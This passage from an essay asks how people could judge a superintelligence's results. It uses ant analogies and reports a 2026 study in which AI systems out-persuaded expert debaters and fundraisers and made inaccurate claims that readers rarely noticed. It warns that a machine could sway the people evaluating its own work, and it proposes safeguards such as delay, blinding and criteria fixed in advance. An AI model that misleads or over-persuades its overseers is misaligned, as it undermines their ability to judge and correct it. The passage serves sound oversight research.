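The same goes for some benefits. In another memoir, the humans may act only in ways that the ants would recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. They may not develop a treatment for the fungus killing the ants, because no ant could understand what they were doing, and many colonies collapse. Had the humans treated the fungus, the ants would easily have appreciated staying alive. People could lose similar benefits by limiting a superintelligence to methods they understand.

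The last memoir is harder to answer. The humans have set up a council to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. The council decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, to see how other colonies turn out. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, an ant that travelled for a year would return to a colony seven years older. No ant can say whether this is good for it. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since an ant that could understand the offer would be a very different creature. If the council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own opinion about what is good for ants.

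People sometimes come to recognise goods they once had no concept of. A four-year-old who sees no point in learning to read may be very glad at 20 that somebody taught her, because by then she has read novels. Her earlier failure came from ordinary ignorance, which experience removed. If a superintelligence gave people something similarly unfamiliar, they might be able to judge it after living with it for a while.

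It is hard to see how something could be good for people if it never made a difference that anybody could feel or care about. Someone might answer that certain things are good whether or not anyone can appreciate them. Conitzer considers the view that there are objective facts about right and wrong, which a superintelligence might discover more reliably than people could. He points out that people might not like the answer, which could be to let humanity slowly die out and fill the universe with lizards. They would also have to accept the answer on trust.

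People also can't tell from the results what the machine could have done instead. In another memoir, humans spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from every danger but never change the ants' way of life. The ants might be completely satisfied with this, much as the buyers were with their air conditioner, and never learn that they could have lived on other planets.

Conitzer's analogy may exaggerate the problem, since people, unlike ants, can ask questions and compare outcomes. He accepts that the gap may turn out to be much smaller, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

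### Who persuades the judge

The 20-year-old's gratitude is good evidence that reading benefits her, because she can compare her life with what it would have been. Gratitude is weaker evidence if whoever provided the benefit has also spent years explaining how wonderful it is. A superintelligence would probably help explain its own results, so it matters how strongly its explanations could influence the people judging those results.

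*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders. In most of the study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them could win £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

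In a separate experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI system each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI system by about 21p.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI systems' advantage came mainly from the amount of information they could produce. The systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI system and studied its replies.

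People were very bad at noticing false claims, which is the most worrying result for anyone who has to judge a machine's work. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with people's sense that their partner had made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with changed minds as accurate ones.

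These systems were following instructions to persuade, and the people they talked to were paid volunteers with little at stake. The study doesn't show that a machine would try to win approval for its own results. There is also nothing wrong with changing your mind because of a good argument. But if a panel approves an outcome after the machine has explained its merits, the approval may reflect the explanation more than the outcome.

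Shorter explanations would help a little, though even the slowed-down systems were about as persuasive as the coached debaters. Waiting seems to help much more. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A panel that waited several months before giving its verdict might therefore escape most of the influence of a single conversation, though it would not escape the influence of a machine its members talked to every day.

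As another safeguard, clinical trials often keep the people who assess the patients from knowing who received the drug. Similarly, judges who had never spoken to a superintelligence could compare two hospitals without being told which one it ran. People could also write down beforehand what would count as success, so that nobody could talk them into a different standard later. But a standard fixed in advance can turn out to be a bad one, as Wentworth's did in his test. Sometimes people will need to change the standard after seeing the results, and it would be safer to leave that decision to someone the superintelligence has had no chance to persuade.
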